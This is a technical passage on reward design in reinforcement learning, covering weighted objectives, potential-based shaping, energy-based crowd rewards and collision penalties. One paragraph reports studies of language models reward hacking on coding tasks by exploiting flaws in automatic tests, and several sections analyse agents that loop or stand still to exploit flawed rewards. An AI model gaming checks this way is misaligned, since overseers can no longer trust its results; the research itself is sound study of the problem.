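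Weights can be awkward to set even when the front is a smooth curve and every trade-off on it is reachable. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, examined why evenly spaced weights tend to produce unevenly spaced solutions. The weight determines the slope of the curve at the best policy, and equal changes in slope can move that policy very different distances along the curve. Suppose the fastest crossing takes 10 seconds with 2 collisions, and every extra 1.4 seconds halves the number of collisions. For a collision weight w of at least 1, the best policy then causes 2/w collisions. Raising w from 1 to 2 removes one collision per crossing, while raising it from 9 to 10 removes about 0.02. Hayes and colleagues warn that an engineer who wants to double a power plant's output can't simply double the weight on output.

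These theorems describe the best policy for each set of weights, and most of them assume finitely many states. A neural network that steers a walker through continuous space may learn a worse policy, so the behaviour may change at a different weight from the one the geometry predicts.

### Can one number express what the designer wants?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that replacing the weighted sum with a more complex formula often does not help. When a rule ranks policies by their expected totals on several sub-rewards, a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the sub-rewards can. Many rules that a designer might want match no weighted sum, except in degenerate cases. Examples are to cross as fast as possible while keeping average collisions below a limit, to minimise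 collisions and use time only to break ties, or to judge a policy by its worst sub-reward. A collision limit, for instance, therefore needs a separate constraint.

The theorem requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate note that a suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one chosen deterministic policy the best. A designer could make weaving the best policy, for example, by giving the walker a reward of 1 whenever it does what a weaving walker would do. But the designer would already need to know how to weave, which training is usually supposed to discover. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones sensibly.

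Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. They say that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is itself the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They add that no weighted sum ranks policies in the concave parts of the Pareto front highest.

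In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) offer a more precise defence. They start from the standard axioms of rational preference and add one about how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. A single reward, with a discount factor that may vary between steps, can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies all of these axioms.

The most relevant axiom here is independence, which requires that if waiting is better than rushing, then replacing rushing with waiting in half of all trips is also an improvement. A limit on average collisions violates it. Suppose the designer wants the fastest crossing with at most 1.2 collisions on average. Rushing breaks the limit, so waiting is better. But the coin-tossing walker, which rushes on half of its trips, averages 13 seconds and 1.1 collisions. It meets the limit and is faster than a walker that always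 waits, so replacing its rushed trips with waiting would make it worse. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that such goals do not always fit their account of goals and purposes. A safety regulator might reply that limits on averages are still useful.

The rule that every crossing should take less than 15 seconds and involve fewer than two collisions causes no such problem. The designer wants the highest probability of an acceptable crossing, which is consistent with independence. A single reward can express this goal if it is 1 at the end of each acceptable crossing and 0 otherwise. The program must then keep track of the elapsed time and the number of collisions, and the reward is sparse. With the right numbers, this reward would select weaving, which no weighted sum of time and collisions can do.

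The axioms also require the designer to rank any two outcomes or call them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this rules out goals whose values can't be compared, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent should do. For tasks that specify which behaviours are acceptable or preferable in a known, finite environment, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

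### Abrupt changes as agents become more capable

Behaviour can also switch when the weights stay fixed but the agent becomes able to learn a new policy. Suppose the designer considers a collision as bad as a five-second delay but sets w to 3. A small network learns to weave and to wait, but it reacts too slowly to people when the agent moves at full speed. The agent therefore waits, which scores −16.6. A larger network also learns to rush, which scores −16.0, so the agent rushes. By the designer's standard, w = 5, the score has fallen from −17 to −20.

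In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They sorted the flaws into wrong weights, wrong measures of the right goal, and measurements that covered only part of the area of interest. They varied capability mainly by changing network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task, and scored each agent on what they defined as the true reward.

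| Flaw | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Limited coverage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pan and colleagues found that only one misweighting lowered the true reward as networks grew, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. Setting the acceleration penalty in traffic, the health cost in the epidemic or the movement penalty in the Atari game too low did not. But the Atari result depends on how one measures capability. When they varied the length of training instead of network size, an agent with too small a penalty for jerky movement at first improved on the true reward and then got worse.

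In their best-known example, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward depends on average commuting time, but the training reward uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept moving fast while the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The choice of reward weight didn't cause this switch, so the example is weak evidence about weights.

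A flawed reward can agree with the true one most of the time and still fail. In most of the tasks, the two rewards had a clear positive correlation, even for trained agents. This can happen because two sets of weights that are not multiples of each other point in different directions, so some changes of policy may raise one return while lowering the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 2022 theorem showing that, under mild conditions, this conflict is unavoidable if the available policies include all small variations of at least one policy.

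Later studies partly confirm the link with capability, but they test language models, which can earn reward by exploiting flaws in automatic checks (reward hacking). *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in model size on coding tasks, with hacking already substantial in a model with 7 billion parameters and more so in one with 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between their success on tests they could see and on hidden tests, though the gap was never zero.

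Task difficulty may explain some of this disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games, and most hacked more often as the games became harder. A stronger model finds more of its tasks easy, so it may gain less from cheating even if it is better at it.

None of these studies changed the weights of a navigation reward, but *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) made a comparable change. It limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update, in steps from 50 down to 10, which made solving problems properly less rewarding relative to cheating. The lower the limit, the sooner both models tested went back to cheating after a period of solving problems properly.

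## Why do some agents stand still or circle instead of reaching the goal?

An agent may stand still or circle because doing so earns more reward than reaching the goal. Or it may have settled into that behaviour during training even though reaching the goal would earn more. The two failures can look identical, but a designer has to change the reward in the first case and the training in the second.

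### Why designers add a progress term

A reward given only for arrival describes the task well, but an untrained agent rarely earns it. A walker that moves at 1.5 m/s and picks a new random direction every 0.1 seconds is typically about 2 metres from its starting point after 20 seconds, and the chance that it is 8 metres or more away is below one in a million. Until an episode ends in an arrival, every return is zero, so the value network learns to predict zero and the policy gradient vanishes.

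An arrival bonus alone can be enough in small environments. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents on a 9-by-9 grid where the agent had to find the one gap in a wall. All ten runs with only an arrival bonus learned the task. With the wall replaced by a strip of lava that ended the episode on contact, average success at the end of training was 76%, and one run in ten never learned. The agents soon learned to avoid the lava, and most failures after that were timeouts on the near side of it.

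A progress term gives the agent feedback from the start, but it can also change which policy is best.

### Extra rewards that keep the best policy the same

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

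F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see its effect on a whole episode, discount the extra rewards and add them up:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, as the intermediate distances did in the undiscounted progress term. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the episode began. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

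Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based rewards have the same effect as building the potential into the initial value estimates. They therefore give the agent a head start without changing the task.

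*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that, in episodes of finite length, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in every state that ends the episode, including a crash. If an episode stops at a time limit, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return. With 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 4% of the last potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the guarantee for a single agent, whereas in a crowd many agents learn at once.

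Designers of driving rewards have rarely used this theory. Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers and judged that 13 included reward shaping. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the best policy would stay the same.

### Bonuses that make looping profitable

The best-known failure involves a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent therefore gained reward on every lap by riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

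Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small numerical example without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back now total 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever, so looping eventually collects more reward than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the pair totals −2, the same as without either change.

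*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that this symmetry is necessary. Let F(a, b) be the reward for moving from progress level a to level b, and suppose that every closed loop earns zero in total. The loop from 0 to b and back gives F(b, 0) = −F(0, b). The loop from 0 to a to b to 0 gives F(0, a) + F(a, b) + F(b, 0) = 0. Combining them yields

F(a, b) = F(0, b) − F(0, a)

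which is a difference between two values of a single function. A reward of 4 per metre approached with a penalty of 3 per metre retreated does not have this form, and an agent that paces back and forth earns 1 for every metre it regains.

Rewarding the level of progress at each step, instead of the change in progress, also fails the test. *ViStep-RL* shows that such a reward favours keeping partial progress over finishing, and more strongly in longer tasks. A walker rewarded for being near its goal would earn more by stopping beside it and never ending the episode. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and may earn more by touching it repeatedly than by scoring.

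Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a one-sided bonus that gave the agent the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal whenever it moved closer and nothing when it moved away. A round trip between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating it indefinitely earns a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, whereas 19 of the 20 runs with only an arrival bonus did. The trained agents looped in almost every test episode. An episode that ran out of time yielded 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the potential-based version of the same distance signal.

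Some designers keep a one-sided bonus but limit how often the agent can collect it. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent moving through street-level images earns early rewards within 200 metres of its goal. It earns them only when it moves closer, and only once at each location, so that it cannot collect them repeatedly by wandering around the goal. A longer route can still earn slightly more than a shorter one, so the paper reports only the reward for arriving.

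Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops of this kind in the driving papers. They suggest that designers who tune rewards by trial and error would notice such behaviour and adjust the reward until it disappeared.

### Does circling earn a steady reward?

Lee and colleagues suspected that their 2018 crowd reward had a similar flaw. To explain why their walkers sometimes took indirect routes, they described a hypothetical walker that circles its target and collects "positive and steady reward signals" without arriving.

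The formula does not support this explanation. The progress term is 4 times the reduction in distance since the previous step, so it is zero at every step for a walker that circles at a constant distance.

An uneven orbit, which alternately approaches and retreats, cannot beat arriving either. Leaving out the weight of 4, the discounted sum of the progress rewards is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

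where d is the distance to the goal at each step. The factors 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the part after the minus sign is a weighted average of all later distances. The walker maximises the sum by making that average as small as possible, which means closing the distance as fast as it can and arriving.

However, an agent loses very little reward by circling close to the goal. In the earlier example, where the 10-metre walk was worth 11.6, a walker that goes straight to within half a metre of the goal and then circles forever earns only 0.07 less, as valued from the start. Once it is there, reaching the goal is worth 1.9, less than the penalty for one step of contact, so if someone is standing in the way, the walker earns more by keeping its distance.

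The smoothness term may also contribute. At 1.5 m/s, a walker is penalised for any turn with a radius under 1.9 metres, so one that narrowly misses its goal must slow down or accept a turning penalty to reach it. Lee and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, but the arithmetic suggests that their reward gave walkers too little incentive to finish and none to circle.

A walker can collect a steady reward for circling if the designer makes the progress term exactly potential-based. With Φ = −4d and γ = 0.95, the reward becomes 4(d − 0.95d′), where d′ is the new distance. A walker that stays 10 metres away then receives 2 at every step, for a discounted total of 40 over unlimited time. Walking to the goal from there also yields 40, because potential-based shaping adds the same discounted total for every policy. The 2018 reward has no arrival bonus, so with this change the walker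 would have no incentive to move, and standing still would avoid collisions. The ordinary progress term gets walkers to their goals because, under discounting, it is not exactly potential-based.

### Why potential-based shaping can still go wrong

The theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that training will find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this with two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the shortest path around obstacles. They measured the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training. On the lava task, agents that saw a 7-by-7 area scored 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 with an arrival bonus alone and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The last two scores did not differ significantly. When the only gap is off to one side, a straight-line potential can penalise a detour the agent needs to make.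 Khabibullaev and Dandekar also cite a drone study in which the success rate at the highest speed was 0% with straight-line distance and about 44% with shortest-path distance.

Because the potential must be zero in a final state, the agent also earned a shaping reward for stepping into lava. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Dying is still worse over a whole episode, because the total shaping reward is the same and the agent loses the arrival bonus. But the agent has not learned this early in training, and 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% with an arrival bonus alone. The same problem should arise in navigation tasks that end each episode at the first collision.

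Some agents also got stuck in loops. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduced the view to a 5-by-5 area, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the simpler wall task, although all ten runs with only an arrival bonus learned it. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.5 to 2.8 in undiscounted reward, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1. The cause of the failures remains unknown. They suspected the steady reward for staying away from the goal, but two of ten runs still failed after they added a constant to the potential to turn that reward into a penalty.

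### Energy as a reward

Hand-set weights for speed and smoothness have no obvious correct values. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to base them on physiology. They started from the hypothesis that people tend to choose movements that use little energy. For each kilogram of body mass, a person walking at speed v uses about

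e_s + e_w v² = 2.23 + 1.26v²

joules per second. The first number is the cost of being upright and alive, and the second is the cost of moving. Dividing by v gives the energy per metre, 2.23/v + 1.26v. A slow walker spends too long on the way, and a fast one spends too much on movement. The two costs balance at v = √(e_s/e_w) = 1.33 m/s, close to the usual human walking speed. Each metre then costs 2√(e_s e_w) = 3.35, so an 8-metre walk costs 26.8.

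The natural reward would be the negative of the total energy used until the walker arrives or the episode ends. Under this reward, a walker may stand still for several unrelated reasons.

When an episode is short, an agent can use less energy by standing still than by walking to the goal. A stationary walker uses 2.23 units of energy per second, so it takes 12 seconds to use the 26.8 units needed for the 8-metre walk. At its best speed, a walker uses energy at exactly twice the resting rate, so a direct walk uses less energy than standing still only if the time limit is more than twice the walking time.

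With a limit of 20 seconds, standing still uses 44.6 units of energy and the walk is clearly better, but training may still fail to find it. An untrained walker moves around without arriving, and uses 89.2 units if it moves at 1.33 m/s for the whole episode. Slowing down saves energy immediately, whereas the saving from arrival appears only once the walker happens to arrive. The updates therefore slow the walker down until it stops. This is a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would be better.

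Discounting can make standing still the best policy again, even with a longer limit. The main penalty for not walking comes from the energy used late in the episode, and discounting shrinks that penalty. The following figures apply a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1-second step to the same 20-second episode.

| Trip | Behaviour | Energy cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Standing still | 44.6 | 19.3 |
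| 8 m | Walking at 1.33 m/s | 26.8 | 20.2 |
| 8 m | Walking at 0.87 m/s | 29.3 | 19.2 |
| 10 m | Walking at 1.33 m/s | 33.5 | 23.6 |

For the 8-metre trip, the best policy is to walk slowly, at about 0.87 m/s, which is barely better than standing still. For the 10-metre trip, standing still is best because no walking speed brings the discounted penalty below 21.7. A perfect learning algorithm would not help, because the objective itself has changed.

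Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* that discounting can make an agent stand still or circle whenever it is able to cycle without reaching its goal. In their example, an agent at position 0 has to reach position 5, and a step from position x costs x + 1. Without discounting, the trip costs 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs 10 and the trip costs 11.4, so the agent never leaves. With a factor of 0.95, staying costs 20 and the trip costs 13.1, so the agent makes the trip. Georgiev and colleagues recommend minimising a physical cost such as time or energy, without discounting, and adding up the cost only until the agent reaches the goal.

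### A progress coefficient that cancels discounting

Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered removing discounting, but found that training became much less stable. They added a progress term instead. A walker heading straight for its goal then receives, per second,

r = −e_s − e_w v² + c v

where c is the reward per metre of progress. They differentiated the discounted return with a computer algebra program and found that the best speed does not depend on the discount factor when c = 2√(e_s e_w). The reason becomes visible after substituting this value:

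r = −e_s − e_w v² + 2√(e_s e_w) v = −(√e_s − √e_w v)² = −e_w (v − √(e_s/e_w))²

The reward is a negative square, so it is never above zero, and it equals zero only at v = √(e_s/e_w), or 1.33 m/s. An agent earns −2.23 per second standing still, −0.14 walking at 1 m/s, and 0 walking at 1.33 m/s. Discounting multiplies each reward by a positive number, so negative totals stay negative and 1.33 m/s remains the best speed for every discount factor.

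Without discounting, the progress reward for a completed trip depends only on the trip's distance, so the best speed is 1.33 m/s whatever the progress coefficient c is. An agent that maximises only the immediate reward r moves at c/(2e_w). The two speeds agree only if c = 2√(e_s e_w), which is 3.35 per metre for a typical walker. Doubling c from this value would make the short-sighted agent run at 2.66 m/s. Halving it would slow the agent to 0.67 m/s, and walking at 1.33 m/s would then earn no more per second than standing still.

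When the agent discounts future rewards, this progress term is not potential-based. Nor should it be, because exact potential-based shaping would preserve the best policy for discounted energy, which on the 10-metre trip is to stand still. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the theorem behind potential-based shaping treats the discounted return as the true objective, while they want to minimise the energy used over the whole trip.

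The derivation assumes a straight, unobstructed walk. In a crowd, a walker sometimes has to wait or go around people, and discounting can then affect its choices again. An arrival bonus also changes the result by favouring speeds above 1.33 m/s, because a discounted bonus is worth more if the walker collects it sooner. All ten rewards in the main comparison include such a bonus.

The same algebra explains one observed case of agents taking detours. An earlier crowd reward combined a progress term with a penalty for deviating from the preferred speed, regardless of direction. Expanding the squared penalty gives an extra reward proportional to speed, even when the agent isn't heading toward the goal. Kwiatkowski and colleagues call the resulting behavior bicycle-like, because an agent that should slow down instead keeps its speed and takes a longer path. If the penalty instead measures the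 difference from a velocity of 1.33 m/s toward the goal, it is proportional to the energy reward with the progress term, and detours no longer add reward.

### Ten rewards in five scenarios

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared ten reward functions in five scenarios, with eight training runs for each combination. Depending on the scenario, agents crossed a circle, walked in opposite directions along a corridor, met at a crossing, went through a narrow opening or waited for a car to move out of the way. Each scenario had 20 to 50 agents and a 20-second limit. All ten rewards included an arrival bonus and a collision penalty.

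The main reward was a curriculum that began with an easier objective, combining a progress term with a penalty for walking too fast. After 200 rounds of training, the reward kept the progress term, replaced the speed penalty with a penalty for energy use, and added a penalty for failing to arrive. The energy penalty included a correction for acceleration, which also made the agents' movements smoother.

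The score is the energy used plus a penalty for not arriving, so lower is better. The table gives the averages for seven of the ten rewards.

| Reward | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Car | Narrow opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main curriculum | 58 | 66 | 78 | 111 | 95 |
| Curriculum without non-arrival penalty | 59 | 66 | 63 | 96 | 115 |
| Energy with acceleration, plus progress | 75 | 74 | 96 | 85 | 106 |
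| Energy without acceleration, plus progress | 67 | 81 | 103 | 108 | 106 |
| Energy without acceleration or progress | 460 | 454 | 451 | 463 | 460 |
| Speeding penalty, plus progress | 59 | 88 | 99 | 120 | 130 |
| Speed matching, plus progress | 60 | 81 | 68 | 126 | 277 |

Removing the progress term raised the score to between 450 and 463 in every scenario, because the agents learned to stand still. A typical person who stands still for 20 seconds uses about 45 units of energy, so roughly nine tenths of the score comes from the penalty for not arriving. The result is strong evidence that the agents failed to reach their goals, but the gap is large because of that penalty, not because these agents used several times as much energy as the others.

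The curriculum's advantage over the other rewards with a progress term is less certain. In the circle, it scores 58.2, almost the same as the 58.6 of the simple speeding penalty, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues adapted from the 2018 crowd reward. The score also favours the energy rewards, because it measures what they train agents to minimise. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use energy as a stand-in for human-like movement and acknowledge that it leaves out long-term goals and subtle interactions between people.

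Further experiments in the circle showed that discounting can make agents without a progress term stop, even after they have learned to walk to their goals. These agents first trained under a different reward, so they did not face the local optimum of an untrained walker. When training continued with energy alone and a discount factor of 0.99, they soon stopped walking, and adding an arrival bonus did not prevent this. With a discount factor of 1, they kept walking and performed as well as agents trained with the main curriculum.

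Agents trained with the curriculum used about 50 units of energy to cross the circle, slightly more than the 45 that a typical walker would use by standing still until the time limit. The experiment therefore does not show that walking was the policy that used the least energy without discounting. The undiscounted agents may have kept walking because they were in a local optimum, where slowing down a little would have used more energy even though standing still would have used less.

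A penalty for not arriving also kept some agents moving, but the result depended on its formula. One version penalised each agent by the energy it would need to finish the trip at the ideal speed. Without a progress term or an arrival bonus, agents learned to exploit this generous estimate by approaching the goal slowly. Another version based the estimate on the agent's own average speed towards the goal and preserved more of the original performance, though fewer agents arrived than with the progress term.

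### Agents that learned to hurry

The curriculum worked less well in the scenario with the moving car, where agents had to reach goals on the other side of a passage that the car blocked until it moved. Agents that began with the speeding penalty learned to rush through in front of the car, and they continued to do so after the reward changed to energy. Agents trained on energy from the beginning waited for the car to pass or walked behind it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that it is hard to move gradually from rushing to waiting, because an agent that waits slightly longer before crossing in front of a car may get hit.

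The average scores, where lower is better, were 111 for the main curriculum and 85 for agents trained on energy with the acceleration correction from the start. But the final rewards also differed, because only the curriculum penalised agents for not arriving. The curriculum without that penalty ended with exactly the same reward as the direct training and scored 96. Given the reported margins of about 8 for this curriculum and 9 for direct training, the two score ranges overlap. Direct training without the acceleration correction scored 108, hardly better than the main curriculum, so the early habit of rushing cannot explain all the differences in this scenario.

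## What happens to a crowd when the collision penalty is raised?

Raising the collision penalty usually reduces collisions, but a high enough penalty can make walkers avoid them by standing still. The penalty at which they stop depends on how the program counts collisions, how many other walkers are nearby and what those walkers have learned.

### Twelve walkers on a circle, fifty at a crossing

In their 2022 study, Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked whether a crowd needs a collision penalty. Their simulated walkers are solid discs, so a collision changes a walker's speed, and a capable agent might learn to avoid collisions without a penalty. They trained 12 walkers to cross a circle under penalties of different sizes. The walkers reached their goals most reliably when the penalty was about 0.05 for each step of contact with a neighbour, and they navigated worse when it was smaller or larger.

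A collision penalty of 0.05 is small compared with the reward for progress, which is 1 per metre. A walker moving at 1.33 m/s earns 0.11 in each step of one twelfth of a second, so it still gains 0.06 per step if it brushes past a neighbour without slowing down. One step of contact cancels 0.05 m of progress under this reward, compared with 0.75 m, or 15 times as much, under the 2018 crowd reward.

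Even this small penalty may help walkers learn because it applies at the moment of contact, whereas the time lost in a jam in the middle of the circle reduces their returns only later. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not test this explanation. They had chosen their learning settings in a search of 1,800 training runs, all with 12 walkers on a circle and a penalty of 0.05, so the settings may favour that value over the others in the sweep.

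The second sweep used collision penalties of up to 20, with 50 walkers at a crossing of two corridors, each 4 metres wide and 20 metres long. Up to a penalty of 1, energy use and collisions changed roughly as expected. At a penalty of 20, fewer walkers arrived because most stood still, yet energy use was the lowest in the sweep.

A rough calculation suggests why, assuming the sweep kept the paper's other weights and a limit of 200 steps. Arrival adds 10, each step subtracts 0.005, and the speed penalty is 0.75 for every metre per second above or below 1.33. Ignoring discounting, a clean 20-metre crossing scores about 29, while standing still until the time limit loses about 200, almost all from the speed penalty. Crossing therefore scores about 230 more than standing still. A collision penalty of 1 would cancel this advantage after 230 steps of contact, but a penalty of 20 would do so after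 12, or one second of contact with a single neighbour. Untrained walkers in a dense crossing could easily exceed 12 steps of contact.

Pacing back and forth at 1.33 m/s would avoid the speed penalty and earn more reward than standing still, but a walker packed in among its own group has little room to pace.

### Why the energy score improved

Energy use is a task metric because it does not depend on the reward weights, but it was misleading here because a short time limit makes standing still look efficient, as it does with energy rewards. The table applies the walking formula to 20-metre trips without interference, with the same limit of 200 steps, or 16.7 seconds.

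| Behaviour | Average energy use | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone walks | 67 | 100% |
| One of two equal groups walks | 52 | 50% |
| Nobody walks | 37 | 0% |

The collision count is misleading too, because a motionless crowd has no collisions. A designer who checked only energy and collisions would choose the worst of the three crowds. Arrival rate reveals the problem, but a designer who used it alone could end up favouring walkers that barge through everyone in their way. Kwiatkowski and colleagues discovered the failure because they measured energy, collisions and arrival rate together.

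In 2023, Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a penalty to the energy score for walkers that don't reach the goal. The penalty depends on the walker's average speed towards the goal, and they set a minimum of 0.1 m/s for that speed to keep the penalty from becoming enormous. By the walking formula, a walker that never leaves its starting point 20 metres from the goal receives a penalty of about 450. A minimum of 0.2 m/s would roughly halve it. The revised score no longer favours standing still, but it now depends on a minimum speed set by hand.

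### What counts as one collision?

Two programs with the same collision weight can penalise the same accident very differently. The following table shows how much a collision reduces the return of a walker 10 metres from its goal. It uses the 2018 weights, a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 3, and assumes that contact does not slow the walker.

| Counting rule | 1 step of contact | 5 steps | 10 steps |
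|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty per contact | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A penalty at every step | 3 | 13.6 | 24.1 |
| A penalty at every step for each of two neighbours | 6 | 27.1 | 48.2 |
| One penalty, and the episode ends | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

A penalty applied once per contact gives a walker no reason to move away after it has touched someone. Applying the penalty at every step during contact gives it a reason, but the total penalty then depends on the length of the step. The 2022 crowd simulator updates its physics ten times for each decision, so counting contacts at every physics update could make the penalty up to ten times larger than counting them once per decision.

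In the 2023 study, a walker may also need extra energy to start moving again after a collision, which adds to the penalty when the reward includes energy use.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control up to 64 simulated cars in traffic scenes reconstructed from recordings of real roads. Reaching the goal added 1 to a car's reward, and each collision or departure from the road subtracted 0.75 without ending the episode. A car that collided once and still reached its goal would therefore gain 0.25, more than it would by staying parked.

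Even with this small penalty, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals in 10,000 new scenes and only 0.44% collided. The goals came from trips that human drivers had completed, so nearly every car could arrive without hitting anything. A small penalty is enough when a car loses almost no reward by avoiding a collision. But each scene lasts only nine seconds, so one collision per 230 cars is still far from safe driving.

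### When a collision ends the episode

If a collision ends the episode, the agent also loses whatever it would have collected afterwards. The full cost is

P + V

where P is the penalty and V is the return the agent would have received by continuing. In the table above, V is 11.6. At 2 metres from the goal it is only 5.9, so the same collision costs 8.9 instead of 14.6.

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones with a reward in which V is large. The drones receive 1 per metre of progress and make 50 decisions per second. At 15 m/s, a drone is penalised by only 1.15 for hitting another drone. It collects 0.3 per step at that speed, so with a discount factor of 0.985 its future progress is worth about 20. Leaving aside the smaller reward terms, ending the episode therefore accounts for about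 95% of the reward lost in a crash. Geles and colleagues let the episode continue after a random 10% of collisions between drones so the policy could learn to recover from minor contact.

V can also be negative, and the agent gains by colliding whenever V is below −P. Suppose a collision ended the episode under the 2022 crowd weights. A walker stuck in a jam loses about 1 per step through the speed penalty, so with 100 steps left, it would gain by bumping into someone if the collision penalty were below about 100.

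Something similar may have happened to the robot arm in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*. At every step, its reward subtracts the distance to the target and a small time penalty. The default collision penalty is 0.2, less than the distance penalty for a single step half a metre from the target. In preliminary runs, collisions ended the episode, and a policy trained without an extra penalty for approaching the pillars ended up colliding in every episode. The paper treats this as a failure to learn and does not identify the cause, but a plausible one is that colliding stopped the per-step penalties. In the final design, the arm can pass through a pillar and receives the collision penalty at each step inside it.

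Ending episodes early also reduces what an agent can learn from each attempt. Teams of exploring agents in *IMAGINE* performed five times better with fixed-length episodes than with episodes that ended at a collision. In the usual method, the first collision both ends the attempt and sends the robot back to the start. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) separates these two effects. When the robot could collide twice before a reset, it succeeded more often in both test environments and learned faster, especially early in training.

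Whether robots can continue after a collision can also change which controller performs better. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026), two evolutionary algorithms, CEM and CMA-ES, each produced a controller for a team of exploring robots. When robots could continue after a collision, the CEM controller explored more sectors on average, 20.4 against 19.4. When a collision stopped a robot for good, the CMA-ES controller explored more, 13.6 against 11.5. Stopped robots became obstacles for the rest of the team, which hurt the more aggressive CEM controller more.

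### When every walker is learning

A walker's best response to a collision penalty depends on what the other walkers do. Suppose two walkers approach each other head-on. Stepping aside reduces a walker's reward by 1, and a collision reduces each walker's reward by w. The table shows one walker's reward.

| | Other goes straight | Other steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | −w | 0 |
| Step aside | −1 | −1 |

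A walker has less need to be cautious when others are. If the other walker always steps aside, going straight is best however large w is, but if the other always goes straight, stepping aside is best once w exceeds 1.

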